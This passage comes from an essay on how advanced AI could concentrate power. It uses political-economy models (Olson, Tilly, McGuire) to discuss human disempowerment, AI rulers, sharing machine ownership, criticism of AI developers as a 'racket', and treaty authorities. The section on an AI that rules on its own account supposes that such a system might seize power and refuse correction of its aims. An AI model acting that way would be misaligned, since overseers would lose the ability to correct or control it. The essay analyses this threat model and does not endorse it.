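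Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for people losing their influence while staying comfortable, perhaps through shares or a basic income. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. People who had already lost their influence would struggle to stop this.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a large assumption, because workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and companies lose sales if their customers have no wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to counter any backlash by influencing governments and public opinion. Their scenario therefore depends on people losing political influence before they use it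 to slow AI down.

Weapons have changed this kind of dependence before, as in an example Drago and Laine take from a study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell after it spread. AI weapons would resemble bronze if only a few governments could afford the chips to run them, and would be more like iron if anyone could run them cheaply. But cheap weapons would also make order harder to keep.

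If Boucoyannis is right that powerful people support parliaments because a strong government can tax them, an authority over AI might well acquire an assembly, since the companies it taxed would want a say in how it governed. But the companies would have most of the seats, because ordinary people would have little left to tax.

### Patience and generosity

Olson expected rulers with long horizons to treat their subjects better. A ruler that didn't age and had no heirs to fight over the throne would have the longest horizon. An AI system might come close, unless newer models replaced it sooner than a king's heir would replace him. But a long horizon makes a ruler care more about future revenue, and this helps its subjects only if they are a good source of that revenue.

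A ruler might collect 1 a year in tax from a village whose land would bring him 4 if he covered it with data centres. Removing the villagers would cost him 100 once. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the extra 3 a year is worth 15 to him, so he would leave them alone, but at 2 percent it is worth 150, so he would remove them.

A ruler whom nobody can replace may also govern badly. Debs describes a study by Besley and Kudamatsu that used data from 1800 to 2007 and found that dictatorships' economies grew faster when the clique around the ruler could replace him fairly easily. A ruler who relied on machines might have no clique to replace him.

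Wealth gives people more reason for hope. If a ruler's machines earned 100,000 and he spent half of 1 percent of it on people, they would get 500, more than the 200 they kept under the old autocrat. He would only have to care about them a little. Drago and Laine agree that abundance could leave people materially comfortable, but doubt that any arrangement in which people have no power would last.

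A ruler's slight concern for people also won't protect them if they have something he values more. A ruler who would give up 500 for their sake would still take their land if using it for his machines would gain him 600. He may also have rivals who spend everything on their armies, and anything he spends on his people would leave him less to match them. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. A race winner with no rivals left could be generous without that risk, but nothing would oblige it to be.

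### A human ruler or an AI one

A human ruler with an army of machines would still need air, water and food, so he would want to keep at least part of the planet fit to live on. He would probably have relatives and friends, and rulers have usually wanted people to admire them. Even if he were a terrible tyrant, he would be unlikely to want a world without people.

An AI system that ruled on its own account would have none of these needs. How it treated people would depend on the aims it got from training. Those aims could be better than any king's, since a system might be trained to care about everyone equally, but they could also leave no place for people. Developers cannot yet reliably determine a system's aims.

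A person who rules through AI and an AI that rules by itself call for different precautions. Courts, legislatures and soldiers who refuse orders can restrain an ambitious politician or executive until he controls an AI army. To make an AI ruler safe, its developers would have to get its aims right before it took power, because it might not let anyone correct them afterwards. The two dangers can also be hard to tell apart. A president who approves whatever an AI system recommends is still the legal ruler, but the system's aims may matter more than his.

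### Giving people a share of the machines

Drago and Laine propose remedies meant to keep people worth investing in. They want to protect the world against AI catastrophes without centralizing control, so that governments have less excuse to seize control themselves. They would also spread AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually give everyone AI that follows its own user's wishes. They also want to tie political institutions more closely to citizens while citizens still have bargaining power.

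If work lost its value, people could live on income from shares in the machines. Owning these shares might also improve the government. McGuire and Olson proved that a ruling majority that earns enough of a country's market income becomes a super-encompassing interest, which taxes only to pay for public goods. Dividends count as market income, just as wages do.

Suppose an economy again follows Y = 80(1 − t)√G, with machines earning four-fifths of the income and people's work earning one-fifth. Most people have votes but no shares, so the voters act as a ruling group that earns a fifth of the income. They set a tax rate of three-eighths and pay themselves a surplus. They end up with about 156, half from their earnings and half from the surplus, and the machines' owners keep about 312.

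Now suppose the owners give the voters a sixth of their machines. The voters then earn a third of all income, which is the threshold in this example, so they cut the tax rate to a quarter and stop paying themselves a surplus. They keep 225 and the owners keep 450. The owners are better off after giving the machines away because the voters no longer gain from taxing so heavily.

This works only because voters control the taxes. If the owners controlled them, they could exempt themselves and would have no such reason to share. A ruler who can overrule the courts could also seize shares as easily as cattle. Ownership therefore protects people best if they get it while they still have votes and courts that can enforce it, as in Norway, which was a democracy before it set up its oil fund.

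It also matters who holds the shares. A government that held them for everyone would receive the income directly, as an oil state does, and could stop passing it on. Individual owners are harder to cut off all at once, but poor ones may sell their shares cheaply to richer ones.

### Are AI developers running a racket?

No company or government yet rules over AI everywhere, but some of the companies that build it also warn the public about it and offer to make it safer. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for its reduction. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of something similar, though it doesn't use the word "racketeer". It says Anthropic warns the public that self-improving AI might escape human control or leave too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". It says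 rival companies are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic for using its reputation for safety to advance its business.

The Center also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement appeared the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

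The signers include AI safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Tilly's definition of a racket covers imaginary threats as well as threats the protector creates. People who think Anthropic exaggerates the danger and people who think it is creating one could therefore both see a racket.

Developers reply that others would build the technology anyway. Amodei argues that holding back deprives people of AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic says in its safety policy that it no longer promises to pause alone because, if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a collective action problem, in which each company would lose ground by being careful alone. The head of Google DeepMind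 has expressed similar concerns, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This reply passes Tilly's test if the developer has little control over the danger. A company whose rivals are a few months behind is much like a king who could not safely disarm alone. But the leader of a race controls more of the danger than a follower. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when it called for the race to slow down. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but believes that Anthropic still reduces the total risk because other companies copy its safety practices. Checking this would require comparing today's risk with the risk in a world without Anthropic.

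The reply also gives no reason to oppose a rule that binds every developer. A company that says it can't stop alone should be willing to support a law that slows its rivals too. Amodei has proposed such limits, but he opposes a complete pause because he thinks people would lose great benefits and that companies can build AI safely. The Center's charge about lobbying matters here because a company that weakened such rules would help keep the race going.

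The other half of the test is what the company charges for. Customers mostly pay AI companies for useful work, not protection. Paying for defences against AI attacks is closer to a protection payment. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A company that sold such defences would be a legitimate protector if the attacks came from other companies' models, but something like a racketeer if they came from its own.

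### What a treaty authority would owe its members

An authority founded by treaty would have to keep its members satisfied, at least while they could still leave. In Lane's terms, the members would own it, so they would want it to protect them as cheaply as possible and collect no tribute. They would first want protection from one another's AI, which would require inspections they could trust.

Safety alone might not hold the members together, because it is a public good and a member that left could still benefit from it. Suppose that each member gives up 20 by slowing its AI and gains 30 in safety, so it is 10 better off than without a treaty. If it left and the others stayed, it would give up nothing and might still get 24 of the 30, which would make it 24 better off. To keep it, the authority would have to offer at least 14 in benefits that only members received, such as access to chips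 or to medicines developed by the members' AI. A bandit leader solves the same problem by giving loot only to the men who fight.

These benefits would go to governments, which might not pass them on. Governments protected by treaty from one another's AI could also come to resemble Tilly's client states, since they would no longer need their people's help against foreign enemies.

But a treaty could also help ordinary people. If competition discourages each country from taxing AI to support its citizens, the members could all agree to a minimum tax and to pay part of it out as income, so that none would fall behind another member by doing so. Governments that still depend on voters have a reason to agree to this now, and inspectors could check payments to millions of people more easily than they could find a secret research project.
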